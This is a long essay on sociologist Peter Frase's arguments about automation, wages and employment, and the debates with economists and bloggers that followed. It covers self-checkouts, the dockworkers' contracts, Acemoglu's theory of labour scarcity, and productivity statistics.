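# Peter Frase on automation, robots and the future of employment

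## After the 2008 recession: what Frase claimed about machines and jobs, 2010–2011

Peter Frase is an American sociologist and an editor of *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine. In blog posts and essays from 2010 onwards, and later in his book *Four Futures* (2016), he argued that machines can take over much of human work and that who gains from this depends on politics.

### A slump with two opposite explanations

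Frase had worked out most of his argument by the end of 2011, and the American labour market that year explains much of the form it took. The recession had officially ended in 2009, but two years later unemployment was still 9.1 per cent. Employers added 103,000 jobs in September 2011, roughly half the number needed just to keep up with population growth. A review of *Race Against the Machine* (2011), an e-book on automation that Frase also reviewed, opens with those figures. Median income had stagnated for about three decades, in good years and bad.

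Weak spending could explain the missing jobs, but it was a poor explanation for an income problem that had begun a generation earlier. Some economists looked for the cause of that problem in labour productivity, the output per hour worked, but they disagreed about whether it had grown too quickly or too slowly.

Tyler Cowen thought progress was too slow. In *The Great Stagnation* he dated the slowdown in median income to about 1973 and read it as a sign that the easy inventions had run out. Had incomes kept to their earlier postwar pace, he reckoned, the median family would have been making over $90,000 a year. Frase (2011), in *Cheap Labor and the Great Stagnation*, quoted these passages and complained that Cowen's remedy amounted to giving scientists more prestige and then waiting. (Frase suspected that the causation also ran the other way, from low wages to slow innovation.)

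Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT argued in *Race Against the Machine* that technology was changing too fast for the labour market to keep up. Their claim is about technological unemployment, which is joblessness that arises because machines replace workers faster than people find new work.

In April 2011 the Associated Press reported that American companies were producing more than when the recession began, with fewer workers, and were hiring too slowly to replace most of the 7.5 million jobs lost. The reporter attributed this to a surge in workers' productivity. The economist Michael Mandel (2011), in *Most Manufacturing Industries Are Still Flat on Their Back*, disputed that there had been one.

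### "The Machines and Us"

Frase's review of the e-book appeared on 25 October 2011. In *The Machines and Us* (2011), he accepted most of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's evidence but little of their politics.

Frase expected some liberals to dislike the subject, since talk about technology gives politicians an excuse to skip stimulus spending. He replied that the shortfall in demand was real and more urgent, and that Brynjolfsson and McAfee had said so too. But he argued that a recovery would only return the country to where it stood before the crash, with median incomes still flat.

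Frase accepted that recent productivity growth had been good and that official statistics probably understated the gain in wealth. He also accepted that computers and robots were displacing both skilled and unskilled labour. Examples included Google's self-driving car, automation in Chinese electronics factories and software that reviews legal documents. Output per person had kept rising while the median income had not, so the problem was distribution. Brynjolfsson and McAfee explained this by arguing that technology favours skilled workers over unskilled ones, creates "superstar" markets in which a few winners take nearly everything, and raises the return to owning capital relative to the return to working.

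Frase found this persuasive but incomplete. He wrote that capitalism had always displaced labour, and the difference now was that workers had lost many of the protections of the postwar decades. Brynjolfsson and McAfee did not discuss politics as a cause.

He gave them credit for avoiding two mistakes. He called one the "end of work" fallacy, after a book by Jeremy Rifkin. It is the belief that permanent mass unemployment must follow if machines take over most of the work people now do. Frase rejected this for two reasons. First, everyone could work less, instead of some people working full time and others not at all. The number of people in work equals total output divided by output per hour, then divided by hours per worker. If output per hour doubles and total output stays the same, a country can halve either its workforce or its working week. Second, there is no known limit to the occupations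 people can invent, and the descendants of displaced farm workers moved into new ones in the twentieth century.

This second reason is less reassuring than it seems, because it concerns only the number of jobs, not their quality. Frase recognized this, remarking that if all else failed, everyone could become a personal servant of the top 1 percent. Brynjolfsson and McAfee relied on the second reason and never considered the first.

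The opposite mistake, the "end of technology" fallacy, is to insist on some obvious limit to what machines can do. Frase thought this was a failure of imagination more than a fallacy. Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave an embarrassing example, a 2004 book that ruled out anything like the self-driving car. Frase allowed that some tasks might never be automated, and in 2011 he thought fine manual work seemed the most likely example. But he didn't want anyone to base an economic analysis or political programme on the hope that machines would never do such tasks.

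In their book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee cited Moore's law and the futurist Ray Kurzweil and described technology as accelerating without end. Frase instead agreed with the science-fiction writer Charles Stross that each particular technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then very fast, then levelling off. The two curves are hard to tell apart from early data. On the standard S-curve, a technology at 1 per cent of its eventual ceiling grows at 99 per cent of the exponential rate, and its growth rate doesn't drop to half until it is halfway to the ceiling. People who extrapolate from the steep part therefore make bad predictions. Frase's example was the mid-century futurists who saw transport improving quickly and predicted flying cars but not the internet.

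The S-curve did not make Frase more doubtful about automation, for two reasons. First, he thought businesses were still in the early stages of using existing technology, so it could continue to displace workers for years even if processors stopped improving. Second, he expected that when computing did flatten out, some other field, perhaps biotechnology, would start to improve rapidly. The second reason is much weaker than the first, because it assumes that the next fast-moving technology will also replace labour, and it isn't obvious that biotechnology would.

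Frase concluded that "rapid automation and technological unemployment will be a reality for the foreseeable future". This is in slight tension with his attack on the end-of-work fallacy a few paragraphs earlier, though the two are compatible on a strict reading. He denied that permanent mass unemployment was inevitable, but said that machines would keep putting people out of work faster than they found other work unless societies changed how they shared work and income. He gave no rate or date for the forecast, so it is hard to say what would have counted against it.

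Frase was angriest in the last part of the review, which dealt with Brynjolfsson and McAfee's remedies. They proposed more entrepreneurship and better education, and set out a 19-point agenda. Frase liked several of the points, such as weaker copyright, more public money for infrastructure and basic research, and social benefits that do not depend on having a job. He thought much of the rest was stale free-market advice. He asked who would buy what all these new entrepreneurs were selling if most people's incomes stayed flat.

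Frase had two larger complaints. Brynjolfsson and McAfee mentioned redistribution only once, and dismissed it because it "does nothing to make unemployed workers productive again". Frase replied that European social democracies had spent decades correcting unequal market incomes through taxes and transfers, and that the results had lasted. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also never considered that people might take some of the gains from productivity as free time, through a shorter working week or year, or through fewer people needing to work at all. Frase's critics tend to miss that he agreed with the pair that "forced idleness is not the same as voluntary leisure", and so supported a federal jobs programme in the short term.

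### Three decouplings

Frase's writing from 2011 contains three decouplings, each a break in the link between two things that used to move together. The three have quite different standing.

1. **Output from employment.** The economy produces more without needing more workers. For the economy as a whole this was a forecast. Frase did have a partial case in manufacturing: in *The United States Makes Things* (2011) he had charted the falling share of Americans in industries that make things, a decline he blamed mainly on technology and only secondarily on outsourcing.
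2. **Wages from productivity.** Workers produce more per hour and their pay does not follow. Frase treated this as a fact about the previous 30 years, and only those years. In the postwar decades wages had risen with productivity, and before that, he wrote, rising productivity had gone along with a shorter working day, which workers won through long struggles.
3. **Income from employment.** People receive money whether or not they have a job. This was a proposal.

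The gap between pay and productivity is a separate problem from unemployment, because it can widen even when everybody has a job. If output per hour rises by 2 per cent a year and employers keep the whole gain, wages stagnate but nobody has to be out of work. Frase himself dated the stagnation in incomes to long before the joblessness of 2011. A chart of the gap is therefore evidence about who had bargaining power, and at best weak evidence about robots.

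The 9.1 per cent unemployment rate also did not show that output had decoupled from employment, because a collapse in spending destroys jobs even without automation. When Brynjolfsson and McAfee later wrote of a "great decoupling" of productivity from employment, Roger Pielke (2012) objected that the two had been diverging for a very long time as the composition of the economy changed. If he was right, the divergence alone could not show that computers had started a new trend.

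Statistics cannot confirm Frase's proposal to separate income from employment, and the case for it does not depend on his automation forecast. In a July post, *Against Jobs, For Full Employment*, he had argued that most of the unemployed need money more than they need a job. He also argued that a country can approach full employment by shrinking the supply of labour. For example, some Americans keep working only for the health insurance. If everyone had insurance, those people would leave, the unemployed would take their places, and unemployment would fall without any new jobs.

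### The self-checkout quarrel and the dockworkers

A month before the review, Frase had started an argument with others on the left about supermarket checkouts. It arose from a news report that Big Y, a chain with 61 stores in Connecticut and Massachusetts, was removing its self-checkout lanes. Outside the Beltway's *Supermarket Self-Checkouts Being Replaced With People* reproduced much of the report. In stores that offered self-checkout, the lanes handled 16 per cent of transactions in 2010, down from 22 per cent three years earlier. A study by Big Y had found delays, confusion over coupons, and theft.

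Erik Loomis, a historian who wrote for the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, was delighted. He called the machines a plan by grocers to employ fewer people, and he was still criticizing them seven years later in *On the Vile Technology of Self-Checkout Counters* (2018). His fellow blogger DJW supplied an argument against them in the blog's *Two Cheers for Luddism* (2011), writing that workers whose field disappears almost never end up better off. They may be all right in a strong labour market, but mostly they are worse off for a long time. Even in the most generous welfare states, unemployment lowers people's living standards and their sense of their own worth. DJW did not object to imagining an economy without menial jobs, provided it did not crowd out practical help. But DJW thought people would need the jobs they had after 2008, and doubted that full employment would return for well over a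 decade.

DJW added that plenty of people find dignity in repetitive work, and that outsiders should be slow to declare a job worthless. Frase (2011), in *The Conservative Leftist and the Radical Longshoreman*, had little patience with this. People without independent wealth take checkout jobs because they need the wage, he replied, so the existence of checkers tells us very little about what checkers value. One doesn't see many trust-fund kids on the tills. (A blogger at Emptywheel, in *I Was that Trust-Fund Kid Working as a Supermarket Checker*, answered that a 14-year-old with a modest royalty income had done exactly that, which is a good line but leaves his generalisation standing.)

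Frase took the point about displaced workers more seriously and called the general principle reasonable. But he objected to making it the centre of left-wing politics, since that would commit the left to defending a shrinking set of jobs indefinitely. The two sides agreed about the gap between pay and productivity but drew different conclusions from it. DJW thought several decades of it were a reason to stop caring about productivity, and even praised office workers who waste two hours a day online as good Luddites, while Frase saw it as a recent political defeat that a later victory could reverse.

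As evidence that workers could do better, Frase cited the West Coast longshoremen, who accepted containers and cranes in 1960 knowing that far fewer of them would be needed. In return, the port operators guaranteed all longshoremen a level of pay, even if there was not enough work for everyone. According to a 2002 *New York Times* article that Frase quoted, the number of these dockworkers fell from about 100,000 in the 1950s to 10,500 in 2002. He also cited Bill DiFazio's book on New York longshoremen with similar guarantees. DiFazio found that they became more involved with their families and neighbourhoods instead of drifting into idleness.

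The example helps distinguish the decouplings. On the docks, output was decoupled from employment, and the contract decoupled income from employment, while the union kept its members' pay tied to productivity. The example only partly answers DJW, who had said that displaced workers *virtually* never come out ahead, which leaves room for exceptions like one union's success. The promise also covered only existing longshoremen and did nothing for people who would have joined the trade in the following decades but found no opening.

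Frase himself saw the more serious weakness, which is that supermarket checkers could never extract the same deal from their employers. They lack the leverage of dockworkers, who can cripple a large part of the economy by closing the ports. He concluded that workers would have to win compensation for technological change through elections and the state. This led him to basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. He presented it as an extension of the dockworkers' agreement to the whole economy, one that would also reach the people whom a union contract leaves out.

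In the comments under his post, Frase wrote that he was starting to wish he had picked an example other than the supermarket self-checkout, because it transfers part of the cashier's work to the customer rather than simply replacing labour with a machine. He still preferred using the machines and doubted that shifting the work was so terrible. But the transfer complicates claims about productivity, because a shop whose customers scan their own groceries can report more sales per paid hour even if the total human effort at the till has not fallen.

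### "Four Futures"

In December 2011 Frase stopped arguing about whether automation would happen and assumed it. His essay *Four Futures* (2011) extends the trend to an economy that needs no human labour and asks what kind of society would follow. He added that wage labour would not end automatically, although people had "falsely predicted over and over" that it would. Frase later explained in *The Comforts of Dystopia* (2014) that the essay grew out of a December 2010 blog post, "Anti-Star Trek". Because *Four Futures* assumes full automation, it cannot be evidence that full automation is coming. Frase called it a thought experiment and described its four societies as simplified types that no real country would match exactly.

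The four futures differ in whether energy and raw materials are abundant or scarce, and whether people live as equals or under an elite. Abundance with equality leads to communism, in which people do work they find fulfilling and nobody needs a wage. Abundance under an elite leads to rentism, in which the owners of patents and copyrights charge everyone else to use the machines. Scarcity with equality leads to socialism, in which a democratic plan limits consumption and gives everyone an equal right to a share. Scarcity under an elite leads to exterminism, in which the rich no longer need the poor and may decide to get rid of them.

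Rentism is the future that bears most directly on jobs. People must earn money to pay the licence fees, yet machines have taken most of the paid work. Frase expected some work to survive for designers, marketers, lawyers and guards, but noted that software and drones could take much of that too. The owners would face chronic underemployment and a shortage of paying customers. They might introduce a guaranteed income to keep the fees coming in, although each company would have a reason to leave the cost to the others. Frase had recommended such an income in September as a gain for workers, but in December he described it as something an elite might use to stay in charge.

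## Why Frase thought cheap labour slows automation, 2011–2014

In July 2011, three months before he reviewed *Race Against the Machine*, Frase argued that automation might arrive slowly because machines have to compete with workers on price, and American labour had become cheap.

In *Cheap Labor and the Great Stagnation*, Frase responded to a report by the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, which found that employers were creating few jobs, most of them badly paid. He considered this alongside Cowen's claim that slow innovation held down incomes, and added that low wages also slow innovation. When labour is cheap, firms have little reason to buy labour-saving machines, and manufacturers have little reason to design them.

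### The ten-dollar checkout machine

Frase's example was the supermarket self-checkout, which he argued about with Loomis and DJW two months later. If a machine costs $10 an hour over its lifetime, including purchase and maintenance, a shop that pays its cashiers $8 an hour has no reason to buy one. A shop that pays them $12 would save $2 for every hour a machine does a cashier's work.

This leaves out the employee who stands near the machines to clear errors and watch for theft. Suppose (this example is not Frase's) that one attendant, paid the cashier's wage, w, watches four machines. Each machine then costs 10 + w/4 an hour. It is cheaper than a cashier only if 10 + w/4 is less than w, so w must be above about $13.33. The $12 cashier keeps the job, because the machine now costs $13. If customers also scan so slowly that a shop needs two machines to replace one cashier, the break-even wage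 rises to $40. Raising cashiers' pay still strengthens the case for machines, but by less, because the attendant's pay rises too.

Frase's argument implies only that higher wages make automation more likely. How far wages must rise before a shop automates depends on details that differ from one machine to the next.

Buying an existing machine is also different from inventing a new one, and Cowen was writing about invention. Frase plausibly connected the two by arguing that manufacturers will develop more labour-saving machines if customers want them. But Cowen dated the start of the slowdown to around 1973, after decades of rising wages. Cheap labour could have prolonged the slowdown, but it is hard to see how it could have started it. Frase claimed only that cheap labour was one cause of the slowdown.

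Frase's remedy was to make labour more expensive. He favoured a higher minimum wage and stronger unions, and hoped rising pay in China would help globally. In the United States, he thought full employment mattered most, because employers would then have to compete for workers everywhere at once.

### Acemoglu's condition

The checkout example assumes that new technology replaces workers. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, had worked out what happens when it doesn't. Frase relied on Acemoglu's paper in a March 2012 post, *Technological Grotesques*, though he admitted that he had barely followed the mathematics.

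The marginal product of labour is the extra output an employer gets from one more hour of work. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, calls a technology strongly labour-saving if improvements to it lower the marginal product of labour, and strongly labour-complementary if they raise it. He proved that scarce labour speeds up technical advance when technology is labour-saving and slows it when technology is labour-complementary.

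In the proof, output is G(L, θ), where L is the amount of labour and θ is the level of technology, and C(θ) is the cost of developing that technology. A developer keeps improving the technology until the next improvement adds as much to output as it costs, so ∂G/∂θ = C′(θ). The cross-derivative ∂²G/∂L∂θ measures both how an improvement changes the marginal product of labour and how a change in the amount of labour affects the value of the next improvement. Losing workers therefore makes further improvement more worthwhile if the cross-derivative is negative, which means the technology is labour-saving, and less worthwhile if it is positive, because fewer people are left to use the new tools.

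A minimum wage above the market level has the same effect as labour scarcity, provided that employers still want fewer workers at higher wages once technology has adjusted. Acemoglu illustrates this with an example in made-up units. Workers supply 1/64 of a unit of labour, the wage is 4 and technology stands at 3/4. Raising the wage by 25 per cent, to a minimum of 5, pushes technology up to 4/5 and cuts employment by 49 per cent, to 1/125. Had technology stayed at 3/4, employment would have fallen by about 28 per cent, so much of the loss comes from the induced technology. Total output in the example can rise or fall, depending on how large a markup the seller of the technology charges.

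Frase cited two historical cases from this literature. H. J. Habakkuk argued that American industry mechanised faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because labour was scarcer in America. Robert Allen argued that high British wages drove the industrial revolution. Acemoglu details Allen's evidence: the spinning jenny, the water frame and the carding machine all cut the labour needed to make cotton, and they spread quickly in Britain but much more slowly in France and India, where lower wages meant smaller savings. These cases fit the theory well, but Britain differed from India in many ways besides wages, and a comparison of a few countries can't isolate the effect of wages.

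Acemoglu was more cautious about the present than Frase. In the growth models that economists use most, expensive labour slows innovation. With a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in macroeconomics, the labour-saving case can't arise. It arises much more naturally in models where machines take over people's tasks, which is how Frase pictured automation. Acemoglu also pointed out that wages have risen over the long run as technology improved, which makes the labour-complementary case look more plausible in general. He thought the advances of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries might well have been labour-saving, but that technology might no longer be labour-saving anywhere. Frase applied the theorem to the America of 2012 without mentioning this caveat.

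The claim about stagnation also requires that something was keeping technology too low before wages rose, such as a monopolist selling it or knowledge spilling over to firms that did not pay for it. If firms choose technology in perfectly competitive markets and one firm's choice has no side effects on others, they already use whatever maximises output net of the technology's cost. Higher wages may then lead them to use different machines, but net output won't rise.

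### Human hotspots and scheduling software

Frase wrote his post in response to a stunt at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas. An advertising agency had homeless people carry wireless hotspots and wear T-shirts reading "I am a 4G hotspot", and passers-by paid a small fee to get online. Many people on Twitter were disgusted. Frase also found it creepy, but he noticed that it was a labour-complementary technology. An hour of a homeless person's time is worth nothing to a wireless company until that person carries a transmitter. On the face of it, anyone who objects to machines because they replace people ought to prefer this kind.

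Frase drew the opposite conclusion. The business depends on people poor enough to accept the job, so he proposed giving them money and housing. The company would then have to install more transmitters, or perhaps send robots round the streets. Fewer people would have work, but nobody would have to serve as infrastructure.

The hotspots are a vivid example, but an odd one to generalise from. Frase divided technology into a kind that exploits labour more intensely and a kind that replaces it, then treated the first kind as Acemoglu's labour-complementary technology. The two are different. A power drill complements labour by making a carpenter's hour more valuable, and a carpenter with some bargaining power gets paid more as a result. Frase wrote that the jobs created by labour-complementary technology tend to be terrible in the long run. Acemoglu's model doesn't imply this, and Frase supported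 it with a link to a blog post about how many people dislike their work.

Frase (2012) had given a better example a month earlier in *The Dialectic of Technology*, which discussed a report on New York shops that used software to adjust staffing to expected sales, sometimes hour by hour. A worker at the department store JC Penney said managers expected staff to check the computer every half hour for their schedules. Frase thought it was a mistake to blame the software. Most workers prefer regular hours, yet those with irregular hours generally earn no more for the same job, which he took as a sign that they were too weak to refuse.

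He then asked what would happen if employers had to pay much more for last-minute changes. Some workers would earn more at first, but later their employers would look for ways to do without them. He admitted that winning a raise and then losing the job to a robot "might sound like a dystopian scenario in itself", but he thought the alternatives were worse. Drawing on Marx, he argued that a firm can raise its profits by working people harder or paying them less, or by producing the same amount with fewer people. If one route is closed, firms turn to the other. If strong workers block the first while law or a lack of inventions blocks the second, the economy stagnates, and Frase believed stagnation usually hurts the left. He therefore wanted workers to push up wages and let employers automate in response.

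### Foxconn

Eight days after that post, Frase thought he had found a current example. Foxconn, the Chinese manufacturer that assembles products for Apple, had announced raises of up to 25 per cent, to about $400 a month, and promised to cut overtime. The announcement followed protests, worker suicides and reports of 14-hour days and seven-day weeks. Frase noticed at the very end of a *New York Times* story that Foxconn also planned to invest in "millions of robots". He wrote that the case would fit his account perfectly if the company kept both promises.

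Two announcements in the same newspaper story don't show that one caused the other. Besides the two routes to profit that Frase had described, firms facing higher wages can raise prices or move to a cheaper country. In the same post, Frase cited figures showing that manufacturing employment was falling even in China. He allowed that some of the fall might come from factories moving to places with still lower wages, but he read the figures mainly as evidence of technological change.

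Foxconn's robots seem to have disappointed, at least at first. In August 2015 Frase was still citing Foxconn as a company that had turned to mechanisation after unrest among its workers, but the *Wall Street Journal* report he linked to, from that May, was about robots that could not yet match humans. Higher pay gives a firm a reason to want a machine, but it can't make a clumsy machine good enough to assemble a phone.

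### What happened when labour became dearer

Since Frase wrote these posts, economists have tested the mechanism on much larger samples. In *People versus machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2018) used American survey data from 1980 to 2015 to study workers with no more than a high-school education. They classed a job as automatable if it ranked in the top third for routine tasks (repetitive work that follows fixed rules). When a state raised its minimum wage by 10 per cent, the share of these workers in automatable jobs fell by 0.31 percentage points, from an average of about 30 per cent.

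The effect was larger in manufacturing, where a 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage cut the automatable share by about 1.8 per cent of its level. In retail, the sector of Frase's self-checkout example, the estimate was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lordan and Neumark also followed individuals and found that people in automatable jobs were slightly more likely to be out of work the next year. The effect was much larger for older factory workers.

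These results fit Frase's argument, but Lordan and Neumark counted jobs rather than machines, and automatable jobs also disappear when a factory closes or moves abroad. Most of the estimates lose statistical significance once Lordan and Neumark allow each state its own long-run trend, although they argue that this is a poor check over such a long period. They also mention that an employer facing a higher minimum wage may get customers to do the work, as at a self-service petrol station. This possibility applies directly to the supermarket example.

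Counting machines is a more direct test. In *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) linked confidential American census records to customs data to see when a manufacturer first imported industrial robots. Frase had attacked Brynjolfsson's remedies in 2011. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, the data cover about 240,000 firms from 1992 to 2021, and the robots came from Japan, Germany and Switzerland.

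States with high minimum wages differ from other states in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. A 10 per cent higher minimum wage was associated with an 8.4 per cent higher rate of robot adoption. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), the version the Census Bureau lists, estimates the effect at roughly 8 per cent across methods.

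This is good evidence for the direction of Frase's claim, at least in factories. The 8 per cent is relative to the average adoption rate, so if 1 firm in 100 adopted robots, a 10 per cent higher minimum wage would raise that to about 1.08 in 100. The customs records also omit robots bought from American suppliers, and the study did not measure what happened to the workers afterwards. Lichtenberg reports similar findings from abroad. After Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5 per cent in 2016, medium and large firms used more robots. In Germany, which introduced a minimum wage in 2015, plants with many workers doing simple, routine manual tasks were the most likely to respond with robots.

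Minimum wages can make labour expensive, but Frase cared more about scarcity, and ageing populations offer a way to test its effect on automation. Younger and middle-aged people do most manual production work, so ageing makes such workers scarce. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) compared countries between 1993 and 2014, measuring ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. Where the ratio rose by 10 percentage points more, firms installed 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3 over the period. Ageing alone accounted for about 35 per cent of the differences between countries in robot adoption.

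Migration could distort the comparison, since young workers may move towards or away from automating countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used birth rates from decades earlier to predict ageing, and got very similar results. As Acemoglu's earlier theorem would suggest, they found no such effect on computers or hand-operated machine tools, which help workers more than they replace them. Still, the study can't show that a raise won by a union would have the same effect as a shortage of 40-year-old welders.

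The history of farming fits Frase's claim more closely. A commenter under his 2011 post said that California's farms mechanised later than Australia's because they could hire low-wage immigrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite a study by Clemens and colleagues, which found that when the United States excluded the *braceros*, temporary farm workers from Mexico, farms adopted mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that were easier to mechanise. They also cite a simulation by Manuelli and Seshadri in which stagnant wages delayed the spread of tractors before 1940.

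The evidence is thinnest for services, where most of the jobs in Frase's examples are. California's $20 minimum wage for workers at large fast-food chains, in force since April 2024, is an obvious place to look. But a proper test would have to count equipment such as ordering kiosks as well as jobs, because a restaurant may cut staff without buying any equipment, or install kiosks and keep everybody.

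### Does the process undo itself?

Noah Yetter, another commenter on the 2011 post, had raised the most serious objection. He wrote that making labour artificially scarce just creates unemployment, because nobody can turn a former cashier into a software engineer. If he was right, Frase's mechanism would tend to reverse itself. Higher wages would lead employers to automate, displaced workers would compete for the remaining jobs, and wages would fall until the next machine cost more than the labour it saved.

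At least the middle of this chain has some support. In a separate study of American commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.25 to 0.5 per cent and the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points.

By 2014 Frase thought a minimum wage wasn't enough. *Guards, Workers, Machines* (Frase, 2014) discusses an article by Ryan Avent of *The Economist*, who had argued that productivity often depends on wages. On this view slow productivity growth can be a symptom of cheap labour, a point Frase used the following year against the journalist Doug Henwood. Frase agreed with Avent that a higher minimum wage gives employers a reason to use less labour. But he also wanted to reduce the supply of labour, through shorter hours and a basic income that would let some people leave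 the workforce.

Acemoglu's numerical example shows why Frase needed both. With a minimum wage of 5, employers want 1/125 of a unit of labour but workers still offer 1/64, so nearly half of the labour on offer goes unused. If the minimum is abolished, the wage falls back to 4 and the level of technology falls too. But if workers offered only 1/125, the market wage would be 5 with no legal minimum and no unemployment, and the better technology would stay.

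If everyone shared the reduction in hours equally, each person would work 49 per cent less at a 25 per cent higher hourly wage, and would take home 36 per cent less. These numbers are only illustrative, and real employers would probably respond less sharply. But as the example shows, shorter hours can protect the hourly wage but still leave workers poorer, unless they receive some of the income from the machines other than through wages.

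Frase accepted that this meant redistribution on a huge scale. Avent had remarked that it "would be very difficult to engineer", which Frase called an amusing understatement. Frase said it would take a class struggle as intense as the ones that built the twentieth century's social democracies.

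## The 2015 dispute with Doug Henwood over productivity statistics

By 2015 Frase was using his argument about cheap labour to answer people who doubted that machines were replacing workers. They argued that if machines were taking over a growing share of the work, labour productivity, or output per hour of human work, would be rising fast. In the United States it was hardly rising.

Doug Henwood had been making this point for about 20 years. He founded the newsletter *Left Business Observer* in 1986 and, according to KDRT's *Behind The News* page, has presented the radio programme *Behind the News* since 1996. Two books provoked him in the mid-1990s: Rifkin's *The End of Work*, and *The Jobless Future* by Stanley Aronowitz and William DiFazio. Frase admired DiFazio's study of New York dockworkers. The title *The Jobless Future* slightly overstated the book's argument. As *A jobless future?*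 (2011) summarises it, Aronowitz and DiFazio expected plenty of work to remain, but never again enough jobs to keep unemployment low.

Rifkin argued that services, which had once absorbed displaced factory workers, were now automating too. Henwood (1996), in *Work and its future*, found no sign of this in the statistics. Over the previous three years output per hour had risen by 11 per cent in manufacturing but by only 1 per cent in private business as a whole. American employment had quadrupled in 60 years. Henwood expected employment to keep shrinking in basic production and growing in badly paid services, which he called a much less dramatic vision than a jobless future.

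### Frase's editorial and Henwood's article

Frase had acknowledged that productivity growth was slow before Henwood returned to the subject. In *Ours to Master*, a March 2015 editorial for *Jacobin*, he mentioned studies projecting that up to 80 per cent of current jobs could be automated. He called some of this hyperbole, though he thought automation was clearly spreading from factories to intellectual work. He added that, "breathless robot hype aside", productivity growth had been at historic lows. One explanation was that a boss with cheap and controllable workers finds it easier to treat a worker as a machine than to replace her with one.

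The editorial also made a new argument for basic income, that it would speed up the arrival of machines as well as share out the gains from them. People with another source of income could turn down low wages, which would make machines more competitive on price. Frase was less optimistic about the dockworkers than in 2011, adding that they had failed to protect their sheltered position and had recently suffered a series of defeats.

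Henwood's article *In the Information Economy, Workers Are Far From Obsolete* appeared on 17 July and criticized the British journalist Paul Mason. Mason had written in the *Guardian* that information technology was reducing the need for work and that a coming wave of automation had stalled only because society could not bear the consequences. Henwood asked whether capitalism had ever skipped an innovation because of its social consequences. He then tried to restate Mason's claim in measurable terms, and settled on the idea that GDP growth no longer brought employment growth.

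Henwood's first test predicted employment growth from the previous quarter's GDP growth. If machines were displacing workers, job growth should have fallen short of the prediction. For the first quarter of 2015, the test predicted 163,000 new jobs a month, and employers added 253,000. Job losses during the recession had been somewhat worse than predicted, but Henwood found that the relationship between GDP and employment was very close and had not loosened.

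The second test was productivity, whose trend growth rate had fallen to 0.4 per cent a year, the lowest since the series began in 1948. The average from 1948 to 2007 was 2.3 per cent. Output per hour takes about 174 years to double at 0.4 per cent, compared with about 30 years at 2.3 per cent.

These two tests are really the same. Output growth roughly equals growth in hours worked plus growth in output per hour, so if firms hire more people than GDP growth would suggest, productivity must be growing more slowly than usual. Henwood more or less acknowledged this by introducing the second test with "put another way". The 0.4 per cent figure is also about the most dramatic available. The economist Dean Baker put average productivity growth since 2005 at about 1.5 per cent, and under 1 per cent only in the last two years. At 1.5 per cent, output per hour doubles in 47 years, which is slow but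 no slower than in the two decades after 1973.

Still, the evidence counts against the view that output and employment had already decoupled. It has no bearing on the gap between wages and productivity, which Henwood did not deny. He wrote that pay and benefits "stink", and blamed politics and class power instead of computer chips.

Henwood argued that productivity was growing slowly because companies preferred to hand cash to shareholders rather than invest it. He pointed out that the one recent acceleration, in the late 1990s, had come from heavy investment in high-tech equipment. He admitted that he had been wrong to believe this acceleration was a mirage when he began his book *After the New Economy*.

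*Jacobin*, which Frase helped to edit, republished the article as *Workers Aren't Disappearing*, but the article does not mention him. Henwood seems never to have answered Frase's argument in writing, though Frase's *Talking* page lists an undated interview with Henwood on *Behind the News*.

### Other economists and journalists with the same objection

Baker had stated the objection most plainly that April in *If the Machines Are Taking our Jobs, They Are Hiding It* (2015), published by the think tank CEPR. He wrote that productivity growth is the measure of how far machines are taking jobs. He granted that a weak economy was probably part of the reason for the low figures, but insisted that fast productivity growth could not be causing weak demand for labour, which he blamed on bad economic policy.

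A year later, Baker responded to a projection that automation could eliminate 47 per cent of current jobs within two decades, which a *Washington Post* columnist had called an "automation bomb". Writing again for CEPR (2016), Baker converted the projection into a productivity growth rate. If 53 people can produce what 100 produced before, output per worker has risen by 89 per cent. Baker put this at about 3.1 per cent a year (3.2 with compounding), roughly the American rate from 1947 to 1973, when unemployment was low and wages rose quickly.

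The conversion makes the 47 per cent figure less alarming. At the 2.9 per cent annual productivity growth that Baker gives for the postwar decades, the labour needed for a fixed amount of output falls by about 44 per cent every 20 years. Most people kept working because output grew too. But the conversion can't show that the next 20 years would go as well, because that depends on whether demand keeps up and who receives the income. Baker also worried that stronger patents and copyrights would send the gains from automation to their owners. This is close to the rentism that Frase had described in *Four Futures*.

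In *The Missing Footprint of the Robots*, Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute looked for direct evidence of automation in investment figures. He reported that growth in information equipment had dropped from 2.5 per cent a year in 1995–2002 to 0.7 per cent in 2007–2014, while software growth fell from 1.3 to 0.3 per cent. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on how output is measured. Mishel also wrote that every kind of investment had accelerated in the late 1990s, but his own table shows information equipment and software growing more slowly then than in 1973–1995. The table's figures do not change the later slowdown, though they make the simple account in which computer investment drives productivity look less secure.

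In *The automation myth* (2015), the journalist Matthew Yglesias drew the most alarming conclusion, that people should be terrified that robots would *not* take their jobs, because an ageing country needs the extra output to look after its old. Output per worker had grown fastest between 1948 and 1973, when employment rose by more than 50 per cent and average annual hours per worker fell from about 1,909 to 1,797. Yglesias hoped that faster productivity growth would again bring shorter hours, along with earlier retirement and longer parental leave, a position close to Frase's.

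### Frase's reply

Frase replied to Henwood and Yglesias on 6 August in *Egyptian Lingerie and the Robot Future* (2015). He described both the claim that "robots will take all our jobs" and the insistence that they won't as recurring arguments. He accepted that productivity growth was historically low, but complained that Yglesias merely worried that productivity might not rise "for some unspecified reason". This was unfair, because Yglesias had written that weak sales left managers with little money for new equipment.

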